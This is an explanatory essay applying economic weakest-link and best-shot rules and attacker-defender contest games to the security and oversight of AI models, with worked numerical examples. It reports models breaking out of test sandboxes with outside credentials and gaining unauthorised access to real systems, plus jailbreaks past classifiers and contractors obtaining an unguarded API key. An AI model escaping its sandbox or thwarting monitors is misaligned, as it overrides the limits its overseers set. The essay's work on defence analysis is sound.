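# Weakest-link and best-shot structure in AI oversight and security

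## Attackers, defenders and the rules that decide who wins

Economists use the terms weakest-link and best-shot for two rules that combine many separate efforts into one result. Under the weakest-link rule, the result equals the lowest effort. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the highest. Both rules come from the theory of public goods, which a whole group enjoys whether or not each member has contributed. Researchers on conflict and computer security adopted them because a defender often has to hold everywhere, while an attacker has to get through only once. Developers of advanced AI face the same imbalance when they protect a model from thieves and misusers, and they may face it again when they try to keep the model itself in check.

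Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, combines several defences, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes most of them. Classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity requests, such as writing exploits, and most biology research, and another Claude model answers instead. These classifiers are separate AI systems that look for misuse and stop the main model from responding, as Anthropic explained when it launched the first Fable model in June 2026. Organisations that want the same underlying model with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.2, apply through a verification programme. Automated monitoring looks for patterns of misuse across many requests, and other measures make it harder to train another model on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic also tests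 whether the model breaks rules of its own accord. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them.

The possible attackers include criminals, distillers and insiders. Criminals who could profit from cyberattacks want a jailbreak, an input that gets past the model's safeguards, and Anthropic built the classifiers expecting them to keep trying. Distillers often work through thousands of fake accounts, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model. With it they could reach Mythos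 Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, running without the classifiers that block biology requests.

The attacker can also be the AI system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic had deliberately left the cyber safeguards off for those tests, and a misconfigured environment at an outside firm let the models reach the internet. "Attacker" is a convenient label for all of these cases and does not imply malice or awareness.

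The defenders include Anthropic's engineers, who build the safeguards, and the classifier models that apply them. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Frontier Design and METR tested the model before release. Under one Anthropic scheme, some business customers also store the records of their own usage and, by default, do any human review themselves.

Security means protecting an AI system, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its safeguards from theft, tampering and misuse, as when a classifier stops a user from extracting an exploit. Oversight means checking and correcting what an AI system does, whether by people or by other models, as when a monitor reads an AI agent's actions and halts a bad one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies the form of oversight that worries many researchers most, in which weaker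 AI systems supervise stronger ones. Security and oversight usually face different attackers, but the same mathematics can describe both because each involves an attacker trying to get past a barrier that a defender maintains.

### Three rules for combining efforts

A defence with many parts needs a rule for how the parts combine. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out three in 1983. Let g1, g2, …, gn be the efforts of n parties and G the protection that results. Then the rules are:

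- Total effort: G = g1 + g2 + … + gn
- Weakest link: G = min(g1, g2, …, gn)
- Best shot: G = max(g1, g2, …, gn)

Before Hirshleifer, economists mostly assumed that the level of a public good was the sum of individual contributions. Under the minimum rule, the smallest contribution sets the level. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells the example that made this rule famous, a low-lying island called Anarchia where each islander builds a dike along a stretch of coast. Once the sea tops the lowest dike, it floods the whole island, so everyone has only the protection that the least careful islander has provided. The maximum rule, under which the largest contribution sets the level, suits cases where the group needs only one success and any member might achieve it.

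Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with the defence of one city. In the total-effort case, a single wall protects the city, and its strength depends on the combined work of the builders. In the weakest-link case, the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters. Varian is mainly interested in who shirks when several people maintain a computer system, and adds that many real systems mix these cases.

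If three builders put in efforts of 2, 5 and 9, protection is 16 under total effort, 2 under weakest link and 9 under best shot. Raising the highest effort from 9 to 10 adds one to protection under total effort and best shot, but nothing under weakest link. Raising the lowest from 2 to 3 instead adds one under total effort and weakest link, but nothing under best shot. The rule therefore determines whose extra work improves protection, and a defender who has the rule wrong can put a lot of effort into work that has no effect.

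There are also rules between the sum and the minimum. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. The result is the plain sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the three builders get 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75. This defence depends most heavily on its worst part but also on the others, so a problem can be mostly a weakest-link problem without being entirely one.

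The sea presses on every metre of the dike around Hirshleifer's islanders at the same time, but a human or artificial attacker has to find the low point first. A security team's defences may well have a serious flaw that nobody ever discovers. In that case, judging the defence by its weakest point shows what a perfectly informed attacker could do, but overstates what the actual attacker will do. The defender and the attacker also face different rules in the same situation. An entry point is a place where one breach is enough to defeat the whole defence. If a system has ten entry points, the defender has to hold all ten, which is the weakest-link rule, and the attacker needs to succeed at any one of them, which is the best-shot rule.

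### The rule belongs to the situation

Whether the weakest-link rule holds depends on the layout of the defences, so it is a mistake to treat the weakest link as a fact about people, such as a careless employee. Brooks's objection to the island story shows this. A nervous islander can build a dike around his whole plot, including the inland border. On a square island that two people split down the middle, each owner's coast is two sides long, and enclosing the plot takes three sides' worth of dike. This costs half as much again for a given height, but after that the neighbour's laziness no longer matters to him. The weakest-link rule no longer holds because the layout has changed, even though the islanders, their budgets and their characters are the same as before.

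The rule that applies to Anthropic's defences also depends on their layout. The contractors with the API key could reach a copy of Mythos Preview that had no blocking classifiers for biology, so the quality of the classifiers on the company's public products was irrelevant. The weakest-link rule describes that entry point well. Distillation is closer to total effort, because a distiller wants a large quantity of output and what one fake account collects adds to what the others collect. Anthropic's own measure of success fits this reading. Help Net Security gives the company's figure as a 90% to 99% cut in the amount of data distillers obtained, which would mean little if a single leaked answer were enough. In testing before release, the best-shot rule favours the defenders, because when three outside organisations look for the same dangerous flaw, only one needs to find it.

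The attacker's aims matter as well as the layout. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, point out that physically unconnected targets can still form a weakest-link system if one success anywhere gives the attacker what it wants. Their example is terrorism, where a single spectacular attack may be enough to influence the audience. By the same logic, a jailbreak that yields one dangerous recipe is a complete success for an attacker who needs only that recipe, but nearly worthless to one who needs a reliable assistant for months.

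### A single contest

Hirshleifer's three rules combine efforts and leave open what happens at each defence when an attacker of some strength meets it. Economists describe that with a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' efforts at one defence into each side's chance of winning there. The most common one goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying and similar competitions. If the attacker puts in effort x and the defender puts in effort y, the attacker wins with probability

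p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

and the defender with probability 1 − p. This is the ratio form, because only the ratio of x to y matters: 110 against 100 gives the same odds as 11 against 10. Equal efforts always give 50%. The exponent r is the steepness, and it governs how strongly a small advantage changes the odds.

If the attacker spends 10% more effort than the defender, so that x = 1.1 and y = 1, the attacker's chance of winning rises with the steepness r. At r = 1, the chance is 1.1/2.1, or 52%. At r = 10, 1.1 to the tenth power is about 2.59, so the chance is 2.59/3.59, or 72%. At r = 50, the power is about 117, so the chance is 117/118, or 99%.

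| Attacker's effort relative to the defender's | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 90% | 47% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 110% | 52% | 72% | 99% |
| 200% | 67% | 99.9% | above 99.9% |

In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain steepness in terms of luck. Suppose each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random shock, and the better performance wins. For one particular family of shocks, this produces exactly the ratio form. Luck matters less and less as r rises, and as r falls towards zero the contest becomes a pure lottery in which effort makes no difference. Nobody can determine r just by inspecting an AI safeguard, but some guesses are reasonable. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same jailbreak can fail on one attempt and work on the next, which suggests a low r for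 a single attempt. A check that accepts or rejects by a fixed rule leaves less to chance, so its r is probably higher.

When r is infinite, the side that puts in more effort always wins, so an attacker who goes from 99% to 101% of the defender's effort goes from certain failure to certain success. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that this is true of the Lanchester equations, a classic model of military combat in which the larger force, after an adjustment for fighting quality, is certain to win. Auctions work the same way, since the highest bid takes the prize. Kovenock and colleagues accordingly call the infinite case the auction and the case r = 1 the lottery, and the choice between them changes how a sensible attacker spreads its effort over several targets. The infinite case is easy to work with, but it can make a slight improvement by the attacker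 decisive, so it matters a good deal whether real defences come close to it.

### From effort to capability, and to chess ratings

People who discuss AI risk tend to talk about capability more than effort, and they tend to picture it as rising steadily. The ratio form translates easily. Measure each side's capability as the logarithm of its effort, a = ln x for the attacker and d = ln y for the defender, and divide the top and bottom of the formula by x^r:

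p = 1 / (1 + (y/x)^r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(a − d)))

The right-hand side is the S-shaped logistic curve. It passes through 50% where the two capabilities are equal, and it is steepest there. The factor r multiplies the gap between the two capabilities. Equal steps on the capability scale represent equal multiples of effort, so an attacker whose computing budget doubles every year moves along the scale at a constant speed.

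In his 1989 paper, Hirshleifer also proposed a logistic curve in raw effort, so that the odds depend on the difference x − y rather than the ratio. With the coefficient of 0.04 that appears in his numerical examples, 110 against 100 gives the stronger side a 60% chance of winning, while 11 against 10 gives it only 51%; under the ratio form, the odds are the same in both fights. A side that makes no effort is certain to lose to any opponent who makes some under the ratio form, but it keeps some chance under the difference form. Hirshleifer thought the latter more realistic where there are places to hide and information is poor. An unguarded server that no intruder happens to notice would be one example. Jia and colleagues show that the two forms are mathematically the same up to a logarithm, so the choice between them depends on whether an attacker gets ahead by having some multiple of the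 defender's resources or some fixed amount more.

Chess players already know the logistic curve under another name. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and a player with rating A beats one with rating D with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − D)/400))

if draws do not occur. The 10 and the 400 are chess conventions and carry no deeper meaning. Setting this equal to the ratio form shows that a rating gap is 400 × r × log10(x/y). The attacker with 10% more effort is thus 17 Elo points ahead at r = 1, 166 points ahead at r = 10 and 828 points ahead at r = 50. Engels and colleagues use the same formula for oversight. They have AI models play games in which one model tries to thwart oversight and another tries to prevent it, and from the win rates they give every model one rating as overseer and another as the overseen.

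However, Elo ratings hide how much steeper some contests are than others, because a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning in all of them. The difference shows up instead in how many points an attacker gains from a given increase in computing power or general ability. Engels and colleagues estimate a rate of this kind separately for each of their games, plotting skill at the game against general ability. Anyone who claims that a defence will give way "suddenly" has to specify which of these quantities is rising slowly, since the attacker's chance of winning can rise gradually with rating points but sharply with spending.

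Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap calls security "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". Plenty of security engineers would agree, and it is natural to extend the idea to oversight. Under the minimum rule, the outcome depends on the weakest defence, but the steepness of the contest there determines how fast the odds change as an attacker improves. At r = 1, an attacker who starts level with the weakest defence and then doubles its effort raises its chance of success only from 50% to 67%. A gradually improving attacker therefore won't necessarily fail until it passes the weakest defence and then suddenly defeat everything behind it. We need to establish whether AI oversight and security are weakest-link problems and, if they are, whether that makes failure sudden.

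## When one breach is enough: the attacker-defender game

The contest formula covers a single defence and takes both sides' efforts as given. A developer defending several entry points must divide its effort among them without knowing where an attack will come, while the attacker decides where to strike and how hard. Each side's best choice depends on what the other does, so economists study the problem as a game. They call the entry points targets and ask how much the defender loses as the number of targets grows.

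Suppose there are n targets. The attacker spends effort x_i on target i and the defender spends y_i, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The contest success function gives the attacker a chance p_i of winning target i, independently of what happens at the other targets. The whole defence then holds with probability

H = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

Let v_D be the value of an intact defence to the defender and v_A the value of a breach to the attacker, both in the same units as effort. The expected payoffs are:

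- Defender: v_D × H − (y_1 + y_2 + … + y_n)
- Attacker: v_A × (1 − H) − (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n)

A defender who protects only nine of ten targets does no better than one who protects none, and the attacker gains nothing more from a second breach. Effort counts against each side's payoff whether or not it succeeds. Solving the game means finding an equilibrium, a pair of plans where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

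### When luck plays a large part

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, solved the game for the lottery rule, where r = 1 and each side's chance at a target is its share of the total effort there. In their equilibrium both sides spread their effort evenly. The amounts at each target are:

- Attacker: x = v_A² v_D^n / (v_A + v_D)^(n+1)
- Defender: y = v_A v_D^(n+1) / (v_A + v_D)^(n+1)

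Each side adds effort at a target until one more unit brings in exactly one unit of expected gain. Let x and y be the attacker's and defender's effort at each target, v_A and v_D the values they place on success, and H the probability that the whole defence holds. The attacker stops adding effort when v_A × H/(x + y) = 1, and the defender when v_D × H × x/(y(x + y)) = 1. Dividing one equation by the other gives y/x = v_D/v_A, so a defender who values success five times as much as the attacker puts in five times as much effort at every target. The defender therefore wins each target with probability v_D/(v_A + v_D), and the whole defence holds with that probability raised to the power n, where n is the number of targets.

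With four targets, v_D = 200 and v_A = 40, the attacker spends about 3.2 on each target and the defender about 16.1, so the defender wins each target with probability 5/6, or about 83%. All four hold with probability (5/6)^4, or about 48%, so the defender loses more often than not despite outspending the attacker five to one on every target.

The attacker goes after all four targets, even though it needs only one, because under the lottery rule the first units of effort at a target raise the odds more than later units do. In this example, the attacker uses about 12.9 units of effort in total. It would win 44% of the time if it put all of that effort into one target, compared with 52% when it spreads the effort over four.

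The defender's expected payoff in this equilibrium works out as

v_D × H × (v_D − (n − 1)v_A) / (v_D + v_A)

This is positive only if v_D exceeds (n − 1)v_A, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. With v_D = 200 and v_A = 40, it is about 32 for four targets and zero for six. Once v_D is below (n − 1)v_A, the defender can no longer gain from defending all the time. It defends all the targets with probability v_D/((n − 1)v_A) and none of them otherwise. With the same values, it defends none one time in six when there are seven targets, and half the time when there are eleven. Kovenock and colleagues later proved that the equilibrium is unique on both sides of the threshold.

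Clark and Konrad found that the defender's payoff falls to zero if there are enough fronts, even when it has an advantage at each one. A company with a live product is unlikely to decide at random whether to defend it, so the surrender result shouldn't be taken too literally. The nearest real case is probably a firm that decides a set of safeguards isn't worth paying for because an attacker would get in somewhere anyway.

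### When the stronger side always wins

Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, solved the same game for the auction rule, where r is infinite. Kovenock and colleagues note that in a single contest where each unit of effort costs the same, any r above 2 leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as an infinite r, so the auction rule is less far-fetched than it sounds.

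Both sides have to randomise, because a fixed plan fails if the other side learns it. If the attacker knew how much the defender had put on each target, it would put slightly more on one of them and win. If the defender knew which target the attacker had chosen, it would guard only that one.

In the equilibrium that Kovenock and Roberson construct, the defender draws one random amount and puts it on every target. If an attacker responds by putting 10 on one target and 20 on another, the 20 is enough to win when the defender's amount is below 20, and both attacks fail when it is above 20. The 10 adds nothing, whereas under the lottery rule it would have given the attacker a separate chance of success. So the attacker strikes one target at most, and picks it at random because the defender would reinforce a predictable one.

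The defender can put matching amounts on all the targets, which takes no more resources on average than drawing a separate random amount for each and makes the weak moments coincide. This helps because a single breach is enough to lose, so being weak in four places at once is no worse than being weak in one. Covering only some of the targets would waste most of the effort, because a tiny attack on an undefended target succeeds. The defender therefore covers everything or nothing. The amounts don't have to match exactly in every equilibrium. But the attacker never strikes more than one target in any equilibrium, whereas much of the earlier work on terrorism had assumed a single attack from the start.

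Suppose there are four targets, the defender values keeping them all safe at 200, and the attacker values a breach at 40. The attacker does nothing 20% of the time. Otherwise it strikes one target with a force drawn uniformly between 0 and 40, and the defender draws its amount from the same range. The attacker wins half of its strikes, so it succeeds 40% of the time. Its average net gain is zero, because each unit of force adds a 1-in-40 chance of winning a prize worth 40. If the prize doubles to 80, the attacker always strikes, the defender leaves every target undefended 37.5% of the time, and the attacker wins 69% of the time.

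More generally, the attacker sometimes holds back if v_D is more than n × v_A, and the defender sometimes gives up if v_D is less. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that this could explain why periods of intense terrorism are rare, even if terrorists have the means to attack more often. Similarly, a quiet year doesn't necessarily mean that a security team's attackers are weak.

The table compares the two rules for v_D = 200 and v_A = 40 as the number of targets grows.

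| Targets | Defence holds (lottery) | Defender's payoff (lottery) | Defence holds (auction) | Defender's payoff (auction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 139 | 90% | 160 |
| 2 | 69% | 93 | 80% | 120 |
| 4 | 48% | 32 | 60% | 40 |
| 6 | 33% | 0 | 42% | 0 |
| 10 | 19% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 20 | 9% | 0 | 13% | 0 |

In every row, the defender holds somewhat more often under the auction rule. It has more at stake and can justify spending more, and luck no longer gives the attacker a chance at every target for little effort. However, the number of targets matters much more than the choice of rule. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, a survey of such games, explain that the rules differ mainly in how the two sides behave. The noise in the lottery removes the need for random plans, so the attacker presses steadily on every target instead of striking unpredictably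 at one.

### Fixed budgets

So far both sides have chosen how much to spend. But someone else often sets a security team's budget, and an attacker may have a fixed amount of computing power or staff. Mathematicians have studied fixed budgets since 1921 in Colonel Blotto games, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields. These games are hard to solve. The General Lotto game is an easier version in which each side must keep to its budget only on average, so it can overspend on one occasion if it underspends on another.

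Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the result for a defender who must hold all n targets when the stronger side always wins. Let B_D be the defender's budget and B_A the attacker's, and let α = n × B_A/B_D. In equilibrium the defence holds with probability

- 1 − α/2 if α is at most 1
- 1/(2α) if α is more than 1

With one target, α is the ratio of the budgets. With n targets, the formula is the same except that the attacker's budget is multiplied by n, so the defender fares as if it were protecting one target against an attacker with n times the budget.

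Suppose the defender has 10 units and the attacker has 1. The defence holds 95% of the time with one target, 75% with five (α = 0.5), 50% with ten (α = 1) and 25% with twenty (α = 2). To get back to 75%, the defender would need 20 units for ten targets and 40 for twenty.

The proof uses two guarantees, one giving a lower bound and the other an upper bound, and shows that the bounds are equal. It simplifies the proof in Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, and covers the case where α is at most 1.

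The defender can draw one amount uniformly at random between 0 and 2B_D/n and put it on every target. This spends B_D/n per target on average, which uses up the defender's budget. An attack of strength x beats that amount with probability at most n × x/(2B_D), and smaller attacks elsewhere add nothing because every target has the same defence. Since the attacker can spend only B_A on average, it succeeds with probability at most n × B_A/(2B_D), which is α/2, so the defence holds with probability at least 1 − α/2 whatever the attacker does.

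The attacker can strike with probability α, at a random target, with a force drawn from the same range of 0 to 2B_D/n. This uses B_A on average. With no defence, the defender survives only if the attacker doesn't strike, which has probability 1 − α. Each unit of defence raises the probability of survival by at most α/(2B_D), wherever the defender puts it, so the whole budget of B_D can raise it to at most 1 − α/2. Neither side can improve on this figure, so it is the value of the game.

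In the example with five targets, the defender puts the same random amount of defense, from 0 to 4, on every target. The attacker does nothing half the time and otherwise strikes one target with a force from 0 to 4. With twenty targets, the defender, rather than the attacker, does nothing half the time.

Kovenock and Roberson's auction result also has the same formula, with the ratio of the two sides' values in place of the ratio of their budgets. A defender with four targets protects all of them 60% of the time if it either values success five times as much as the attacker does or, in the budget version, has five times the attacker's budget. In both versions the defender's chances fall smoothly as the attacker gets stronger, which is relevant to the claim about sudden failure.

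These results depend heavily on the assumption that budgets bind only on average. With 10 units and five targets, a defender could put 2 units on each, and an attacker who could never use more than 1 unit at once would lose every time. That attacker would also lose against ten targets with 1 unit on each, since the defender wins ties. The attacker's 25% chance of success with five targets comes entirely from its freedom to save up and strike with as much as 4 units. An average budget is a reasonable description of criminals, who can save money and rent a lot of computing power for a short time. But an AI system with a fixed level of skill can't save up skill from one attempt for another, so the n-fold handicap probably overstates the problem of defending against it, at least where the defender has enough resources to match the attacker's full strength at every target.

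### Several kinds of resource

In the game above, any unit of effort works equally well at any target, but real defences are more specialised. Training staff to recognise fraudulent emails, for example, does little to stop a flood of traffic that takes a server down. In *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games*, Paarporn, Aghajan and Marden (2025) gave each side a separate budget for each kind of attack. The formula for the defence's chance of holding stays the same, but α is now a sum of ratios, the attacker's budget divided by the defender's for each kind of attack.

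If the ratios for three kinds of attack are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, α is 0.8 and the defence holds 60% of the time. If only the worst ratio counted, it would hold 70% of the time. So even when one breach is enough, the stronger defences also contribute some of the risk. In the extreme case, a defender with no resources against one kind of attack has an infinite ratio there and always loses.

Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn extended this in August 2026 to defenders whose resources work against more than one kind of attack, while the attacker's resources remain specialised. A table of weights shows how effective each resource is against each attack. The defender decides how to divide every resource and does best with the division that minimises α.

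In Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn's main illustration, the attacker has 3 units for one kind of attack and 1 unit for another. Suppose the defender has 2 specialist units, which work only against the first kind, and 10 generalist units, which are fully effective against the second kind and 80% as effective against the first. If the generalists could work only against the second attack, α would be 3/2 + 1/10 = 1.6, and the defence would hold 31% of the time. When they can work against both, the defender does best by assigning about 57% of them to the first attack. That lowers α to 0.69, and the defence holds 66% of the time with the same total resources. They found that flexibility helps most when specialists are scarce, as in this example.

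In the solution, the attacker also chooses each kind of attack with a probability proportional to that attack's ratio. In this example, it uses the first kind about two thirds of the time, and the better-defended side still receives about a third of the attacks.

Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn proved the exact result for two kinds of attack, where the defender has one specialist and one generalist resource. For more kinds of attack, they proved an upper and a lower limit on the defender's chances. In a test with five kinds of attack and randomly generated budgets and weights, the two limits differed by less than one part in ten million, so the formula very likely holds more widely.

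### How people played the game

Kovenock and colleagues tested the lottery and auction versions on 96 students at Purdue University, with half playing each version. Each game had four targets. A successful defence was always worth 200 tokens, while a successful attack was worth 40 tokens in some rounds and 80 in others. Each student played 20 rounds at each attack value, switching between attack and defence halfway through, and faced a randomly chosen opponent in every round. Students lost whatever tokens they put on the targets, and the experimenters paid them real money for a random selection of rounds.

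| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker wins: theory | Attacker wins: observed | At most one target attacked: theory | At most one target attacked: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 52% | 51% | never | 54% |
| Lottery, 80 | 74% | 68% | never | 51% |
| Auction, 40 | 40% | 33% | always | 89% |
| Auction, 80 | 69% | 68% | always | 81% |

The win rates are close to the theory's predictions, and a larger prize made attackers more successful under both rules, as expected. Defenders also behaved roughly as predicted. Under the auction rule with the larger prize, they covered all four targets in 62% of rounds, compared with a predicted 62.5%, and covered none in 30%, compared with a predicted 37.5%.

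The attackers under the lottery rule are the main exception. They should have attacked all four targets every time, but they did so in only 24% of rounds with the small prize and 32% with the large one. More than half the time they attacked one target or none. Kovenock and colleagues think the students probably followed a rule of thumb, which was to concentrate on one target because one success is enough. The same rule of thumb would produce nearly perfect play under the auction rule, so the good fit there is weak evidence that anybody worked out the equilibrium.

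It is less clear whether attackers earned less by concentrating on one target. When Kovenock and colleagues left out attackers who had spent more than twice the predicted amount, those who attacked a single target earned 3.8 tokens on average with the small prize, and those who attacked all four earned 6.7. With everybody included, the figures were 2.8 and 3.1, and with the large prize the single-target attackers earned very slightly more. Many of the students who attacked all four targets also spent far too much, which offset the advantage.

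Overspending was common. Under the lottery rule, both sides spent between 21% and 47% more than the theory predicts. Defenders facing the larger prize lost 14 tokens per round on average, though they could have guaranteed no loss by spending nothing. They also failed to cut back when the attacker's prize doubled, whereas defenders under the auction rule cut their spending by about a third. So although win rates under the lottery rule closely matched the theory, much of the spending did not.

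A defender can't tell from an attacker's habits which rule applies. An attacker who keeps striking one place at a time may be responding correctly to a contest with little luck in it, or may just find it natural to concentrate on one target. Students playing for about $25 also differ from professional criminals, and even more from AI systems, which might calculate better or have quite different habits.

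### What the models assume

All of these games have a single round in which both sides move at the same time. This matters most under the auction rule, where the defender relies on the attacker not knowing the random amount it has drawn. In the earlier case with four targets and values of 200 and 40, an attacker who could see the defender's amount before striking would put slightly more on one target and win practically every time, instead of 40% of the time. The defender would then do better to put 40 on every target and let the attacker see it. No attack would be worth its cost, and the defender would keep 200 − 160 = 40, the same as its average payoff in the original game. This works only if the defender has enough at stake. If the attacker's prize were 80, full cover would cost 320, which is more than the defence is worth. Users of a public AI model can often test its safeguards before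 they attempt anything serious, so assuming simultaneous moves probably overstates how well the defender would do there.

The models with costly effort also assume that each side knows what success is worth to the other, and the budget models assume that each knows the other's budget. In their survey, Kovenock and Roberson describe games without this knowledge as relatively neglected. A defender who underestimates the attacker's prize can lose much more often. Suppose a defender with four targets believes the prize is worth 40 to the attacker when it is worth 80. Under the auction rule, the defender never puts more than 40 on a target, so an attacker who puts 40 on any one of them is practically certain to win. Under the lottery rule, the same mistake raises the attacker's chance from 52% to about 72%. An AI developer can't easily find out what a jailbreak is worth to the people looking for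 one, and an estimate off by a factor of two would not be surprising.

In the basic games, all targets are equally exposed and a breach of any one does equal damage. The incident with the contractors' API key showed that Anthropic's systems did not fit that description. The versions with several kinds of resource relax part of this assumption by letting the balance of strength differ between attacks, but the attacker still needs only one success. Paarporn and Marden describe equal exposure as an extreme case. Kovenock and Roberson's solution also covers networks in which the attacker must defeat every target in some group before it gains anything.

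## Entry points, layers and shared weaknesses

Every target in the basic attacker-defender game is an entry point, so the attacker wins by breaching any one of them. Most real defences also contain layers, which are barriers that an attacker must pass in addition to others. A barrier guards an entry point if its failure alone lets the attacker win, and it is a layer if something else, working as intended, would still stop the attacker. The defender must hold every entry point but needs only one layer to hold, so the best-shot rule applies to layers.

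Whether a safeguard protects an entry point or is only one layer can depend on the attacker. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 and the model itself doesn't refuse. A criminal who wants one exploit can now get it, so for them the classifiers were protecting an entry point. A criminal who needs the model's help for weeks still has to escape the automated monitoring, so for them the classifiers were only a layer. Schneier (1999) complained in *Attack Trees* that "security" has no meaning until someone asks "Secure from whom?" and for how long, and the test for entry points needs the same information.

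### The attacker's own weakest link

An attacker needs to breach only one entry point, but a single attack usually takes several steps, and the attacker has to succeed at all of them. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, built a method of defence on this fact at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They divided an intrusion into seven stages, which they called a kill chain:

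1. Reconnaissance: the attacker picks targets and collects details such as email addresses.
2. Weaponization: it hides an exploit and a remote-access program in a file, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: it sends the file by email, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, through a software flaw or because a user opens it.
5. Installation: a back door gives the attacker lasting access.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts the attacker's server.
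7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what it came for, usually stealing data.

If the stages are independent, an attacker with a 90% chance of success at each of an intrusion's seven stages completes all of them 48% of the time. At 80% per stage, the figure is 21%. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders, because one effective countermeasure at any stage stops the intrusion.

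They illustrated this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December, the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a previously unknown exploit. In March, the group changed its packaging and delivery and got past the defences at those two stages, but it reused the same exploit. By June, the defenders had countermeasures at every stage from weaponization to command and control. At least one countermeasure was in place each time, and the group's new exploit was of little use while it kept reusing its other methods.

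However, the conclusion about inherent advantage is too general. A stage protects the defender only if it has a working defence, so a company with working defences at two of an attack's seven stages has two layers of protection. Some attackers can also skip stages. The contractors with the API key, for example, didn't need to deliver or install any malicious software.

Security specialist Richard Bejtlich made a related point about detection in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, a 2009 post on his TaoSecurity blog. In the familiar defender's dilemma, an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise an organisation. The post adds an "intruder's dilemma", in which the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start responding. A larger intrusion leaves more signs. If the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each sign, independently of the others, an intruder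 who leaves 20 signs has only about a 12% chance of escaping notice.

Bejtlich made this conditional on the defender being able to see what is happening on its machines, which security teams often can't do because they don't own the computers. TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), posted the following month, also concedes that an intruder who stays briefly and takes little data is harder to detect, but adds that short stays and small thefts are both good for the defence. This is somewhat reassuring for a company worried about the theft of model weights, which are very large files, but not much help if the attacker wants one dangerous recipe, which fits on a page and does its damage after the conversation has ended.

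### Many entrances with several layers each

A large system usually has many ways in and several layers behind each. Let p be the attacker's chance of passing one layer, k the number of layers at each entrance and n the number of entrances. If everything is independent, the attacker's chances are:

- At one particular entrance: p^k
- At one or more of the n entrances: 1 − (1 − p^k)^n

If the attacker has a p = 10% chance of getting past each layer, it gets through an entrance with three layers 0.1% of the time. With 100 such entrances, it gets through at least one 9.5% of the time. The system is then about as safe as a single entrance with one layer, even though it has 300 layers in total.

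A fourth layer at every entrance would reduce the attacker's chance of success from 9.5% to 1%. Without that layer, the defender would have to close 90 of the 100 entrances to get the same result. But the calculation assumes that every entrance has all its layers. If one of the 100 has a single layer instead of three, the attacker's chance rises from 9.5% to 18%, so that one entrance adds about as much risk as the other 99 together. The contractors' API key, which led to a model without biology classifiers, opened an entrance of this kind.

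These figures hold p fixed, whereas in practice both sides would change their efforts if the layout changed. Kovenock and Roberson allowed for this in their solution under the auction rule. Their full model mixes two kinds of network. In a weakest-link network, every target is an entry point. In a best-shot network, the attacker must win every target, so the targets are layers. The attacker wins overall by defeating any one network. Everything then depends on a single number, the defender's exposure:

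exposure = number of entry points + the sum of 1/k over all layered groups

where k is the number of layers in each group. Exposure takes the place of the number of targets in the results for the simpler game. With the values used before, 200 to the defender and 40 to the attacker, the defence holds 90% of the time with one entry point, 95% with one group of two layers and 97% with one group of three.

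A group of three layers counts as a third of an entry point because the attacker doesn't know which layer is defended. The defender picks one at random and puts all its effort there, so the attacker needs enough force at all three. An attack of a given strength therefore takes three times as much force in total, and the defender can deter it with a third of the effort.

In the simple calculation, a third layer makes a breach ten times less likely, but in the game it cuts the risk only from 5% to 3.3%. This is partly because the defender spends less when it has more layers, with average spending falling from 20 with one layer to 10 with two and 6.7 with three.

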